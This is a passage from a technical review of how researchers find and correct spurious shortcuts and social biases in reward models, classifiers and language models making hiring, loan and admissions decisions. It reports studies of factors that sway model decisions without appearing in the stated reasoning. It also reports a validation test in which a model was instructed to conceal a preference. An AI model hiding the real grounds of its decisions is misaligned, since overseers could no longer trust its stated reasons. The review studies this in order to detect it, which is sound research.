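Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first three steps of their pipeline on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. They found many cues:

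- In the section that tests whether answers stay on topic, answers of more than 300 words were more likely to be among the rejected ones (an odds ratio of 6.4), as were answers with more than three bullet points (6.1).
- In the safety section, apologetic language was associated with preferred answers (25.5). The strongest cue was a refusal in response to a request about personal information (161).
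- In mathematics, the preferred answers more often contained a phrase offering to help solve the problem step by step (22.7).
- In a section on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates passed.

These are correlations in a benchmark, and the researchers did not test whether any reward model relies on them. They say they recovered known biases of reward models, but the best-known length bias favors longer answers, and here the longer answers were the rejected ones. The refusals raise the same problem as the insults, because refusing to reveal someone's personal information may be what makes an answer good.

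Other research has tested reward models themselves. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) persist in five high-quality reward models. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine candidate biases. Their method found known biases and new ones, including preferences for redundant spacing and hallucinated content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) took biases proposed from 50 pairs of answers and used edits to narrow them to six likely ones, such as a preference for polished language.

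Researchers use the same kind of test for social cues. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) adds phrases that indicate race or gender to otherwise identical text and checks whether the reward model's preferences change. People rarely write such phrases in real conversations, but they make it easier to isolate the effect of the demographic cue.

### Paired edits in hiring, lending and admissions

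Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used paired edits to study how seven language models released in 2025 decided whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student. The models wrote out their reasoning before each decision, and the researchers looked for factors that affected the decision without appearing in that reasoning as a justification.

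For each task, a language model read 30 of the inputs and proposed factors that might influence a decision. A second model wrote two versions of each input, one with the factor and one without. A third checked whether the versions differed in anything else relevant. The researchers then collected a decision on each version, using up to 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 student applications.

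For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected Christopher Taylor, a student with perfect grades and an SAT score of 1130, calling the score a "significant hurdle". It admitted Christina Taylor, whose application differed only in name and pronouns, and suggested that the score might not fully reflect her potential. Neither explanation mentioned gender. One pair proves little because a language model's output is partly random and the decision might change on a second attempt, so the evidence comes from counting results across many pairs.

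The researchers used McNemar's test for this. Suppose that a model judges 1,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in gender, and makes the same decision on both versions in 900 of them. In the other 100, it accepts only the woman 67 times and only the man 33 times. The effect is (67 − 33)/1,000, or 3.4 percentage points. McNemar's test ignores the 900 pairs and calculates how surprising the split in the other 100 would be if gender made no difference:

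(67 − 33)² / (67 + 33) = 11.56

A value this high would occur by chance about 7 times in 10,000, which would be convincing if gender were the only factor tested. But Arcuschin and colleagues tested dozens of factors at a time and made the threshold stricter in proportion. With 80 factors, the threshold is about 6 in 10,000, so this result would narrowly fail. The average effect they reported was also 3.4 points, so the method probably misses some real effects of about that size.

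The table shows how many of the seven models had each bias and the range of the effects in percentage points. It covers only factors that the models cited in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

| Factor and direction | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, favouring women | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Race or ethnicity, favouring Black or other minority applicants | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
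| Religion, favouring minority religions | None | 1 model, 3.7 | None |
| English without errors | None | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | None |
| Formal tone | None | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | None |
| Fluency in Spanish | 1 model, 4.0 | None | None |

The same procedure therefore found effects of both protected attributes and writing style features, and these were similar in size. No gender effect favoured men, and no racial effect favoured the majority group. Earlier research that tested hand-picked factors on the same résumés found effects in the same directions.

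Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination against women and minorities, but say they have no direct evidence. One could test this by comparing models before and after that training, or by varying the job, since every résumé in the hiring task was for a software engineering position.

About a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which seems to conflict with the strict threshold. This is probably because the method for the intervals treats the two versions of an application as unrelated samples, which makes the intervals wider than they need to be for paired data.

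### Factors that the reasoning mentions

A factor may still have had an effect where the table lists "None". In a follow-up test, English proficiency changed hiring decisions by 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79% of its responses, so the researchers did not count it as hidden. For the same reason, they excluded a 20-point preference for applicants who lived near the job.

Models also differ in how often they mention a factor. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses to student applications, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1. Grok therefore had no hidden biases in admissions by this measure, although Arcuschin and colleagues say the underlying biases still exist. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats groups differently should look at the effects of all the factors tested, including those the model mentions.

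To check that the method works, the researchers instructed one model to always approve one kind of applicant and always reject the other. The method detected 34 of 40 cases when they told the model to hide this preference, and correctly excluded all 40 when they told it to state the preference. Because the preference was absolute, this test does little to show whether the method can detect effects as small as 3 points.

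### What the proposing model thinks of

Both pipelines can find only features that a language model proposes. Arcuschin and colleagues tell the model to imagine a biased or malicious person making the decision, and they give protected attributes as an example of what to look for, so it is not surprising that the model proposed gender and race. The discovery of identity terms on CivilComments is more impressive because GPT-4o had no such hint.

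The results are fairly stable when the proposals change. Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with an open model, which also proposed nine of the original ten MultiNLI features. Arcuschin and colleagues ran their loan test five times on one model. They found a gender bias every time, biases for formal tone and correct English four times, and a bias towards minority ethnicities twice. They never found opposite biases in different runs. But a single run could easily have missed the ethnic bias, so failing to find a bias in one run does not prove that the model lacks it.

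Ravuru and Srivastava's features also have to be rules that a computer can run on the text. This works for word lists and lengths but not for topic or style. Some social cues, such as a dialect that differs from standard English in many small ways, are hard to write as rules.

### Edits that change more than one thing

A counterfactual edit supports a conclusion about one feature only if it changes nothing else. In Arcuschin and colleagues' study, the automatic check removed 42% of the proposed factors, including 65% of those for hiring, because the two versions differed in other ways. It removed résumé length because the longer versions also contained more achievements, so a preference for them could be reasonable. It also removed age, because making an applicant older gave them more experience.

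Whether an edit can change one feature without changing others has little to do with whether that feature is social. Gender and race are comparatively easy to test because a name or a pronoun can signal them, while age, like length, is hard to change on its own.

Some of the edits that passed were also imperfect. In the study's example of tone, Gemma 3 27B rejected a casual request for a vacation loan and approved a formal one. But the formal version also described the vacation as "much-needed" and said the applicant's family would benefit. The model may have responded to the mention of the family rather than the tone.

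Ravuru and Srivastava's example has a different flaw. The original sentence says that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" may take a certain form because "no one" knows the style. The edit says the temples "cannot" take that form. "Cannot" is still a negation, but the rule's word list doesn't include it, so the pipeline recorded the feature as removed. Edits like this could make a model's reliance on negation look smaller than it is, and a count of removals based on the rule would not reveal the problem. A reviewer who checked 100 of the edits found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 correctly removed the feature.

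*RATE* (2024) offers a partial correction for reward models. Language models often change grammar or tone when they rewrite a text, so comparing an original with its rewrite mixes those changes with the intended one. The method rewrites the text a second time to restore the original feature. Researchers can then compare the two rewrites, and side effects common to both should cancel out.

Small effects should also be compared with those of ordinary edits. In another test, Arcuschin and colleagues used three sets of rewrites to measure the effects of several factors on Gemma 3 12B. Signs that an applicant was Black raised the acceptance rate by 2.0 to 2.3 points. A statement that the applicant would relocate raised it by 2.2 to 3.1 points, and basic office software skills by 1.2 to 2.2. On this model, the effect of race was real but no larger than that of some minor qualifications.

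### Language as a sign of ethnicity

QwQ-32B favored applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it. The model might favor language skills in general, or it might treat Spanish as a sign of ethnicity. Arcuschin and colleagues compared four languages on four other models, with 200 pairs for each combination.

| Model | Spanish | Mandarin | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
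| Gemma 3 12B | +5.0 | +5.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +4.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +4.5 | +1.5 | +2.0 | 0.0 |

They conclude that the preference probably has an ethnic or cultural component, because French and German had little effect. The evidence is suggestive at best, since none of the effects passed the strict threshold and the test did not include QwQ-32B. The preference could also be practical, as Spanish is much more widely spoken in the United States than the other three languages and may be more useful to an employer there. Combining each language with names from different ethnic groups could help separate these explanations.

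English proficiency is ambiguous in a similar way. The edits added grammatical errors to loan applications, and errors may suggest that the applicant is an immigrant. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) studies a related case: how reward models respond to African American Language. A dialect is both a way of writing and a sign of a social group, so editing it changes both. For features like these, an edit can show that the model relies on the language, but not whether that reliance is a harmless shortcut or a social bias.

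### Deciding whether the reliance is wrong

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic change in decisions that a feature causes. They describe each result as a candidate for further review, not a finding of discrimination, and leave that judgement to the people who use the method. Ravuru and Srivastava call their features "spurious" because they asked GPT-4o for patterns that are not essential to the task. A later filter drops any rule that applies to more than 90% of the examples with a given label, on the grounds that the rule is part of the label's definition. The filter did not remove insults because they appear in too few toxic comments, even though an insult can make a comment toxic.

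For most harmless features, we can tell from the task alone, without a moral theory, whether a model should rely on them. For example, the number of words two sentences share does not determine whether one follows from the other. Social features more often require a judgement about the particular use. Grammatical errors are weak evidence of whether someone will repay a loan, and penalising them could disadvantage immigrants. For a job that consists of writing in English, the same errors could be a good reason to reject an applicant.

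## Fixes that change how much each training example counts

The fourth premise is that the same methods fix harmless shortcuts and social biases. Reweighting methods are a good test of it, because researchers have used them on both for years. They leave the inputs and labels alone and change how much each training example counts. Ordinary training gives every example the same weight, while these methods in effect minimise a weighted loss:

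(1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ · ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

These methods differ in how they choose the weights *w*ᵢ and in whether they need group information for each example. None corrects label bias, and giving more weight to a group with wrong labels also gives more weight to those errors.

### Balancing the groups in the worked example

In the earlier example, a core cue agrees with the label 80% of the time and an attribute does so 90% of the time. Of 1,000 examples, 450 fall in each of the two groups where the attribute matches the label, and 50 in each of the two where it doesn't. To make every group count as 250 examples, a developer would weight each example in the large groups by 250/450, or 5/9, and each example in the small groups by 250/50, or 5.

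| Core cue | Attribute | Examples | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | 5/9 | 400 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | 5/9 | 100 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 5 | 100 |

The attribute is now right for 500 of the 1,000 weighted examples, no better than a coin toss, while the core cue is still right for 800. The log-odds of a positive label become:

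*c* · ln(0.8/0.2) + *a* · ln(0.5/0.5) = *c* · ln 4

The attribute has dropped out, so the best predictor ignores it. This holds whether the attribute is a lake or a religion.

The weights have to depend on the label and the attribute together. Each value of the attribute already covers half of the examples, so balancing the attribute alone would change nothing. Balancing the labels alone would also change nothing.

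### Four ways to choose the weights

Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues introduced, looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest loss:

min over *f* of max over *g* of (average loss of *f* on group *g*)

During training, the algorithm keeps raising the weight of groups with a high loss. The table shows the effect in the example with the logistic loss.

| Predictor | Loss where the attribute matches the label | Loss where it doesn't | Average loss |
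|---|---|---|---|
| Best use of both cues | 0.10 | 1.67 | 0.25 |
| Core cue only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training selects the first predictor because its average loss is lower. Group DRO selects the second because its largest group loss is 0.50, compared with 1.67 for the first. No predictor that uses only these two cues can have a lower largest group loss, because that loss is at least the average loss when the four groups are balanced, and that average cannot be lower than 0.50.

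A large network can fit every training example, which leaves almost no loss on any group, so Group DRO has no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method became reliable only when they kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, by strongly penalizing large weights or stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Dataset | Standard settings: ordinary / Group DRO | Strong penalty: ordinary / Group DRO | Early stopping: ordinary / Group DRO |
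|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% / 76.9% | 21.3% / 84.6% | 6.7% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% / 41.1% | 37.8% / 86.7% | 25.0% / 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% / 66.4% | No benefit | 66.0% / 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, the restrictions made ordinary training worse, because a model that cannot fit every example gets the rare ones wrong first, since they contribute least to the average loss. Group DRO instead loses some accuracy on the common groups, and with early stopping its average accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower. Accuracy on the rare groups rose substantially for both the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA.

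Models also generalise worse on small groups. In Waterbirds, with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *n*_g is the group's size and *C* is a constant that the developer tunes. With the same *C*, the adjustment for a group of 100 examples is ten times that for a group of 10,000.

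Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Just Train Twice does without them:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, usually for a short time.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model in which each of those examples counts λ times.

In the worked example, a first model that relied on the attribute would misclassify exactly the 100 examples in the small groups. With λ = 9, those examples would count as much as the other 900, and the attribute would no longer help predict the label. A first model that relied on the core cue would instead misclassify the 200 examples where that cue points to the wrong label. Any λ above 4 would then make the cue wrong more often than right. The method therefore works only if the first model relies on the shortcut. It also gives extra weight to mislabelled examples, because a model that has learned the right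 rule will disagree with their labels.

Deep Feature Reweighting changes only the last layer. A network first turns an input into a list of numbers, *h*(*x*), and its last layer then combines those numbers into an answer. The method has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Draw equal numbers of examples from each group and fit a new last layer to them.

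It assumes that *h*(*x*) already contains the core feature and that the old last layer gave it too little weight. If *h*(*x*) lacks the core feature after ordinary training, a new last layer cannot recover it.

A product of experts starts from a feature that the developer suspects. A small "bias-only" model learns to predict the label from that feature alone. The main model then trains as its partner, and training judges the two by their combined prediction:

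*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*_main(*y* | *x*) · *p*_bias(*y* | *x*)

After training, the developer discards the bias-only model. In the worked example, the bias-only model would learn log-odds of *a* · ln 9. The best combined prediction is *c* · ln 4 + *a* · ln 9, so the main model has to supply only the core cue's part, *c* · ln 4. At the start, the combined prediction gives the correct label a probability of 90% where the attribute matches it and 10% where it doesn't. Each mismatched example therefore affects the main model's training nine times as much as a matched one, the same ratio as in the balanced groups.

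### BLIND

It is easiest to judge whether a method for shortcuts also works on social bias when researchers deliberately apply it there. *BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) treats social bias as a special case of shortcut learning. It adapts the debiased focal loss, which other researchers had built for annotation artifacts such as negation words in sentence pairs, and applies it to race and gender bias without using demographic labels.

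The original loss used a second model that saw only the suspicious features. Orgad and Belinkov replaced it with a "success detector", which receives the main model's internal representation of a text and predicts whether the main model will classify it correctly. The detector knows nothing about the task. If *p*_S is the probability that it gives to what actually happens (success or failure), the loss for one example is:

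−(1 − *p*_S)^γ · ln *p*_main(*y* | *x*)

With γ = 0, this is the ordinary loss. With γ = 2, an example whose outcome the detector predicts with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01, and one it predicts with only 50% confidence has a weight of 0.25, or 25 times as much. The reasoning is that if a simple detector can predict the main model's success without information about the task, the main model is probably using a simple feature.

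They tested BLIND on two tasks. In the first, BERT classified the sentiment of 100,000 tweets, and each tweet's dialect (African American English or mainstream US English) stood in for the writer's race. In the second, BERT predicted people's occupations from their biographies, and the pronouns indicated gender. They compared BLIND with methods that use demographic labels, including INLP and RLACE, which erase demographic information from the model's representation, and a version of BLIND's loss whose detector predicts the demographic group instead of the model's success.

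| Method | Demographic labels | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap | Biographies: correlation | Biographies: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 77.9% | 0.267 | 86.4% | 0.136 | 0.809 | 1.559 |
| BLIND | No | 76.1% | 0.240 | 82.6% | 0.137 | 0.694 | 1.097 |
| Same loss, demographic detector | Yes | 76.2% | 0.124 | 83.4% | 0.122 | 0.602 | 0.709 |
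| Just Train Twice | For model selection | 76.7% | 0.194 | 84.6% | 0.136 | 0.761 | 1.417 |
| INLP | Yes | 75.6% | 0.196 | 85.3% | 0.131 | 0.782 | 1.216 |
| RLACE | Yes | 73.5% | 0.142 | 86.6% | 0.131 | 0.809 | 1.413 |

Lower is better in every column except accuracy. The gap is the typical difference in true positive rates between the two groups. The correlation measures how closely each occupation's gap follows the share of women in its training data. Sufficiency measures how much a person's true occupation still depends on gender once the prediction is known.

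On tweets, BLIND had the smallest effect of any method in the table. It reduced the gap by 0.027, about a fifth of the reduction from the same loss with demographic labels. On biographies, it lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and did not change the gap, but it beat INLP, RLACE and Just Train Twice on the other two measures. A developer who looked only at the gap would therefore miss that BLIND did fairly well on sufficiency. Results on a second language model, DeBERTa, were similar, except that accuracy on tweets rose slightly.

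The drop in accuracy is partly due to how Orgad and Belinkov chose their settings. Without demographic labels, they could not select the settings with the least bias, so they picked the most aggressive ones that kept at least 95% of the best accuracy.

BLIND therefore shows that a fix for annotation artifacts can reduce social bias, but the comparison with demographic labels shows how much bias it misses. The detector finds examples that are predictable for any reason, so BLIND may also reduce the weight of a biography that is easy to classify because of a core feature, such as a mention of performing surgery. Orgad and Belinkov cite the view that every simple correlation in a complex language task is spurious, which is the broadest of the three senses that Schwartz and Stanovsky distinguish.

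### Twenty algorithms on the same datasets

In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and trained more than 10,000 models. The table shows worst-group accuracy for six of the algorithms when developers have no group labels for training or for choosing settings. Methods that need groups use the classes instead. For example, Group DRO protects the class on which the model does worst.

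| Method | Waterbirds (harmless) | MultiNLI (harmless) | CelebA (social) | CivilComments (social) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 66.4% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| Group DRO over classes | 73.1% | 64.1% | 68.3% | 61.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 65.1% | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 89.0% | 63.8% | 73.7% | 64.4% |
| Resampling to balance classes | 70.0% | 66.8% | 74.1% | 61.0% |
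| Milder reweighting of classes (square root) | 71.0% | 63.8% | 66.9% | 68.6% |

The best method improved on ordinary training by 19.9 points on Waterbirds, 16.5 on CelebA, 5.4 on CivilComments and 0.4 on MultiNLI. The gains were large on one harmless dataset (Waterbirds) and one social dataset (CelebA), and much smaller on the other harmless and social datasets. Yang and colleagues classify only Waterbirds and CelebA as having a spurious correlation, which suggests that the type of shift matters more than whether the attribute is social. But these are also the only two image datasets, so the results can't show whether the type of shift or the kind of data explains the difference.

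Just Train Twice is the exception, since it did much worse than ordinary training on both social datasets. This may be because the attribute alone predicts the label poorly in CelebA and CivilComments, so the first model's errors probably include many examples that are hard or belong to the rarer class. The drop in performance also seems to depend on tuning. When Yang and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings, Just Train Twice scored 65.0% on CivilComments, close to the 66.2% of ordinary training.

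Group labels helped Group DRO much more. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) quotes the benchmark's results with known groups as 78.6% on Waterbirds and 89.0% on CelebA, compared with 73.1% and 68.3% in the table. The paper's own method, SCER, adds a penalty to the worst-group loss when the classifier relies on differences between groups with the same label. It reached 91.2% on Waterbirds, where the spurious feature is the background, and 91.4% on CelebA, where it is gender.

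Yang and colleagues also tested how developers without group labels should decide when to stop training. Choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class cost 2.4 points of worst-group accuracy on average, compared with the best possible choice. Choosing by overall accuracy cost 10.2 points. On the four main datasets, the second cost follows the imbalance between labels:

| Dataset | Difference in label shares | Worst-group accuracy lost by choosing on overall accuracy |
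|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 70 points | 18.6 points |
| CivilComments | 65 points | 13.7 points |
| Waterbirds | 54 points | 7.2 points |
| MultiNLI | 0.1 points | 3.7 points |

The two social datasets lose the most, but they are also the most imbalanced. Someone who compared the datasets without considering the labels could wrongly conclude that these two lose more because of their social content.

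On representative datasets, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which accuracy figures do not show. In toxicity detection, precision is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic. Giving toxic comments more weight makes a model catch more of them but also flag more harmless ones.

### The ranking that reversed

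In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava compared fixes on a harmless shortcut and a social one, again using BERT and RoBERTa. They built the groups from rules their pipeline had discovered, so the methods needed no human group labels. For sentence pairs, they trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, which measures reliance on word overlap. For toxicity, they measured accuracy on the worst-performing of 16 groups in CivilComments. All figures are averages over three training runs.

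| Method | HANS: BERT | HANS: RoBERTa | CivilComments: BERT | CivilComments: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4% | 74.5% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | No better than ordinary | No better than ordinary | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Retraining the whole network on balanced groups | 56.8% | 76.7% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Product of experts with reweighting | 65.0% | 78.6% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
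| Just Train Twice | 58.2% | 72.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, product of experts with reweighting did best on HANS, raising BERT's accuracy by 12.58 points, but worst on CivilComments. Last-layer retraining did best on CivilComments, raising BERT from 58.97% to 71.84%, but gave no useful improvement on HANS. They left Just Train Twice out of the CivilComments comparison because BERT made errors on only about 3% of the comments, too few for the second model to learn from.

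Even the best fix left much of the harmless shortcut in place. HANS contains three kinds of misleading sentence pair, in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. With this fix, BERT's accuracy on the three kinds rose from 10% to 55%, from 1% to 19%, and from 5% to 35%.

Either social content or the structure of the tasks could explain the reversal, and Ravuru and Srivastava favour structure. They argue that a new last layer is too simple to undo the shortcuts in sentence pairs, which involve patterns spread across three labels, such as the overlap between the sentences. In CivilComments, identity terms are associated with a single label, and the network already separates toxic from non-toxic comments well.

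Other results support their view. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds, where the attribute is harmless, so the method's success does not depend on social content. It failed on MultiNLI in this benchmark too.

Label imbalance is another structural explanation. Only a small share of comments are toxic, and BERT's worst group after ordinary training was toxic comments that mention Christians. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups also balances toxic and non-toxic comments, which would raise accuracy on such a group even if identity played no part. Ravuru and Srivastava's comparison is consistent with this. Worst-group accuracy still rose to 64.8% when they built the groups from the ten single words most strongly associated with toxicity, all of them insults, although it varied by about 7 points between runs. In Yang and colleagues'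 benchmark, the mild reweighting of classes, which ignores identity, gave the best result on CivilComments. MultiNLI already has equal numbers of each label, so balancing them has no effect.

This comparison doesn't rule out an effect of social content, because it covers only two tasks, which also differ in the number of labels, the imbalance between them, the form of the shortcut and the kind of test. A better experiment would add a meaningless word to the toxicity data with the same frequency and correlation as an identity term. If the same fix worked best for both, social content would be an unlikely explanation.

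Social content does matter in deciding which result counts as better. Ravuru and Srivastava trained a product of experts using their rule-based features and compared its accuracy with the average for three simpler ways of finding features, across 16 groups (harmless and toxic comments about eight identities). The rule-based version was more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, with the largest gains for comments about Black and LGBTQ people. It was less accurate on toxic comments about all eight, by up to 5.9 points. Average accuracy over the 16 groups was almost the same as with ordinary training (77.6% and 77.7%).

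That version flagged fewer harmless comments as toxic, which is the error people usually worry about here. It scored lower on worst-group accuracy than a product of experts built on insults alone (66.0% versus 69.3%) because its worst group consisted of toxic comments. To decide whether it is an improvement, we have to judge how much worse it is to silence a harmless comment than to leave an abusive one online, a judgment we don't need to make when a model misclassifies a duck on a lawn.

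### BERT and RoBERTa

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on much more text. The extra text seems to have helped on HANS but not on CivilComments. Yang and colleagues found a similar difference on CivilComments, where RoBERTa scored 63.1% and BERT scored 66.2% when they used group labels to choose the settings.

Their results on Waterbirds resemble those on HANS. They trained the same type of image network from three starting points, each pretrained on more photographs than the last. Worst-group accuracy after ordinary training rose from 51.2% to 69.9% to 82.7%.

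Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that stronger pretraining may lead a model to absorb demographic associations more deeply. This is plausible because internet text contains a lot of abuse aimed at minorities, and a model that learns more from such text could also learn the association between minorities and abuse better. By contrast, more text gives a model better ways to compare two sentences than counting shared words. But the evidence on the social side comes from only two language models and one dataset. The difference between the models also disappeared after last-layer retraining, when RoBERTa reached 72.1% and BERT 71.8%. RoBERTa's representation therefore contains enough information to do as well as BERT, and its disadvantage comes mostly from how the last layer uses that information.

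### Which groups to balance

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that balancing men and women in training can fail to close a gap between them, and that balancing a different set of groups can close it.

The experiment is modelled on chest drains, which Olesen and colleagues had identified as a source of differences in model performance between the sexes. Each dataset has a label *Y*, an attribute *A* that the model can use as a shortcut, and a second attribute *S* that defines the groups to protect. *A* matches the label in 95% of the examples with one value of *S* and in 80% of those with the other. A model that relies on *A* will therefore work better for the first group on similar data, even though *S* itself does not predict the label.

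| Dataset | Label | Shortcut *A* | Groups to protect *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Even or odd | Background colour | Digit colour |
| Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | Smiling or not |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

Alloula and colleagues trained models with different choices of groups and tested them on data in which *A*, *S* and *Y* were unrelated. The next table averages the results for Group DRO and for resampling, which draws equally from each group.

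| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse *S* group | Gap between the *S* groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| *S* | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| *S* and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| *A* and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| *A*, *S* and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Balancing the groups meant to be protected did no better than balancing random groups. Each value of *S* covers half of the examples, and the labels are balanced within each half, so the four combinations of *S* and label already have equal weight. Resampling to balance them therefore leaves the link between *A* and the label unchanged. Balancing can break that link only if the groups combine *A* with the label.

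Alloula and colleagues measured how close each choice of groups can bring the training data to the test data, in which all eight combinations of *Y*, *S* and *A* are equally common. If *q*ᵢ is the weighted share of combination *i*, the divergence they report equals:

(1/8) Σ ln[(1/8)/*q*ᵢ]

The divergence is 0.527 for the original data, and balancing *S*, with or without the label, doesn't change it. Balancing *A* and the label reduces it to 0.113. Some divergence remains because 80% of the examples with a misleading *A* come from one value of *S*, so giving them more weight creates a new link between *S* and the label. Balancing all three brings the divergence to zero. Models did better when the divergence was smaller, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 in magnitude.

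In the X-ray data, the shortcut is harmless and the protected groups are social, while the reverse is true in CelebA. The overall pattern was similar across the datasets, which is evidence that the same rule for choosing groups applies to both kinds of attribute. The rule also tolerates some labeling errors, since results got noticeably worse only when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong.

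Developers should therefore decide whom to protect when choosing groups to check for a social bias, but diagnose the cause of the bias when choosing groups to fix it. In 10 of 16 experiments, training on the *S* groups gave worse overall performance than ordinary training, so Alloula and colleagues advise against balancing groups just because there is a gap between them. Their experiments cover only spurious correlations, though. If a model did badly on women because it had seen few of them, balancing the sexes could be the right fix.

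### How much of a gain is chance

Many of the differences between methods are only a few points of worst-group accuracy, which is a noisy measure. The smallest group in Ravuru and Srivastava's MultiNLI results has 87 examples, so one example changes that group's accuracy by 1.1 points. At 70% accuracy, the standard error for a group that size is about 5 points.

Trying many methods and reporting the best one can also exaggerate the improvement, because the best score may be partly luck. Marchenko and Somov (2026) measured this effect for prompts, the instructions that developers give to a language model, in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*. On CivilComments, they compared 36 prompts with a starting prompt, using Gemma 3 12B. The best one raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments) on the worst group by 1.9 points. If none of the 36 had been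 better than the starting prompt, the best would still have appeared to gain 2.7 points on average by chance. They did not test reweighting, but the same problem arises whenever someone picks the best of many candidates by worst-group accuracy.

A rough calculation gives the same figure. The 95% confidence interval for a prompt's gain was about 5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 1.3 points. The largest of 36 independent errors averages about 2.1 standard errors, or 2.7 points. The errors were not independent, however, because every prompt was tested on the same comments. Marchenko and Somov therefore drew 4,000 random resamples of the test data. In each one, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its resampled gain and recorded the largest difference. That difference was at least 1.9 points in 74% of the resamples.

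On MultiNLI, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 points expected by chance, and only 1.4% of resamples produced a gain that large. The MultiNLI groups in this study were genres of text, such as fiction and transcribed speech, unrelated to negation words, so this result does not show that harmless shortcuts are easier to fix than social biases. The worst group on CivilComments also remained the worst in fewer than half of the resamples, compared with about nine in ten on MultiNLI, and this instability makes large gains by chance more likely.

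The number of groups also affects whether a real improvement shows up as significant. When Marchenko and Somov treated the MultiNLI test data as a single group, 17 of 22 optimised prompts had a significant gain. When they divided the same examples into ten random groups and looked at the worst one, none of the prompts did. Real improvements are therefore more likely to go undetected on a benchmark with 16 groups, such as CivilComments, than on a benchmark of the same total size with four.

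Worst-group accuracy can also understate an improvement for the group that started out worst. In a toxicity test in six languages, one prompt raised balanced accuracy on Amharic, initially the lowest of the six, by 6.1 points. German then had the lowest accuracy, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. For a social bias, the gain for Amharic speakers may be the result that matters.

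This kind of selection probably doesn't explain the 12.9-point gain from last-layer retraining on CivilComments. The gain is large and appeared on both language models, and Ravuru and Srivastava compared only a handful of methods. Differences of one or two points, including many in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, are much less informative.

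## Fixes that remove a feature or steer a trained model

Reweighting makes a feature less useful for predicting the label, but the feature is still available to the model. Other fixes remove the feature from the model's internal representation or from the training data, or change how a trained model responds. Researchers have used these on chest drains as well as on gender and race, so they also test the fourth premise.

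### Erasing an attribute: a small example

Concept erasure changes a model's internal representation of an input so that a classifier can no longer predict an attribute from it. Suppose a representation consists of the two cues from the earlier worked example, the core cue *c* (right 80% of the time) and the attribute *a* (right 90% of the time), each equal to +1 or −1.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Orgad and Belinkov later compared with BLIND. It has three steps:

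1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representation.
2. Find the direction that the classifier uses, and remove the part of every representation that lies along it.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until it does no better than guessing.

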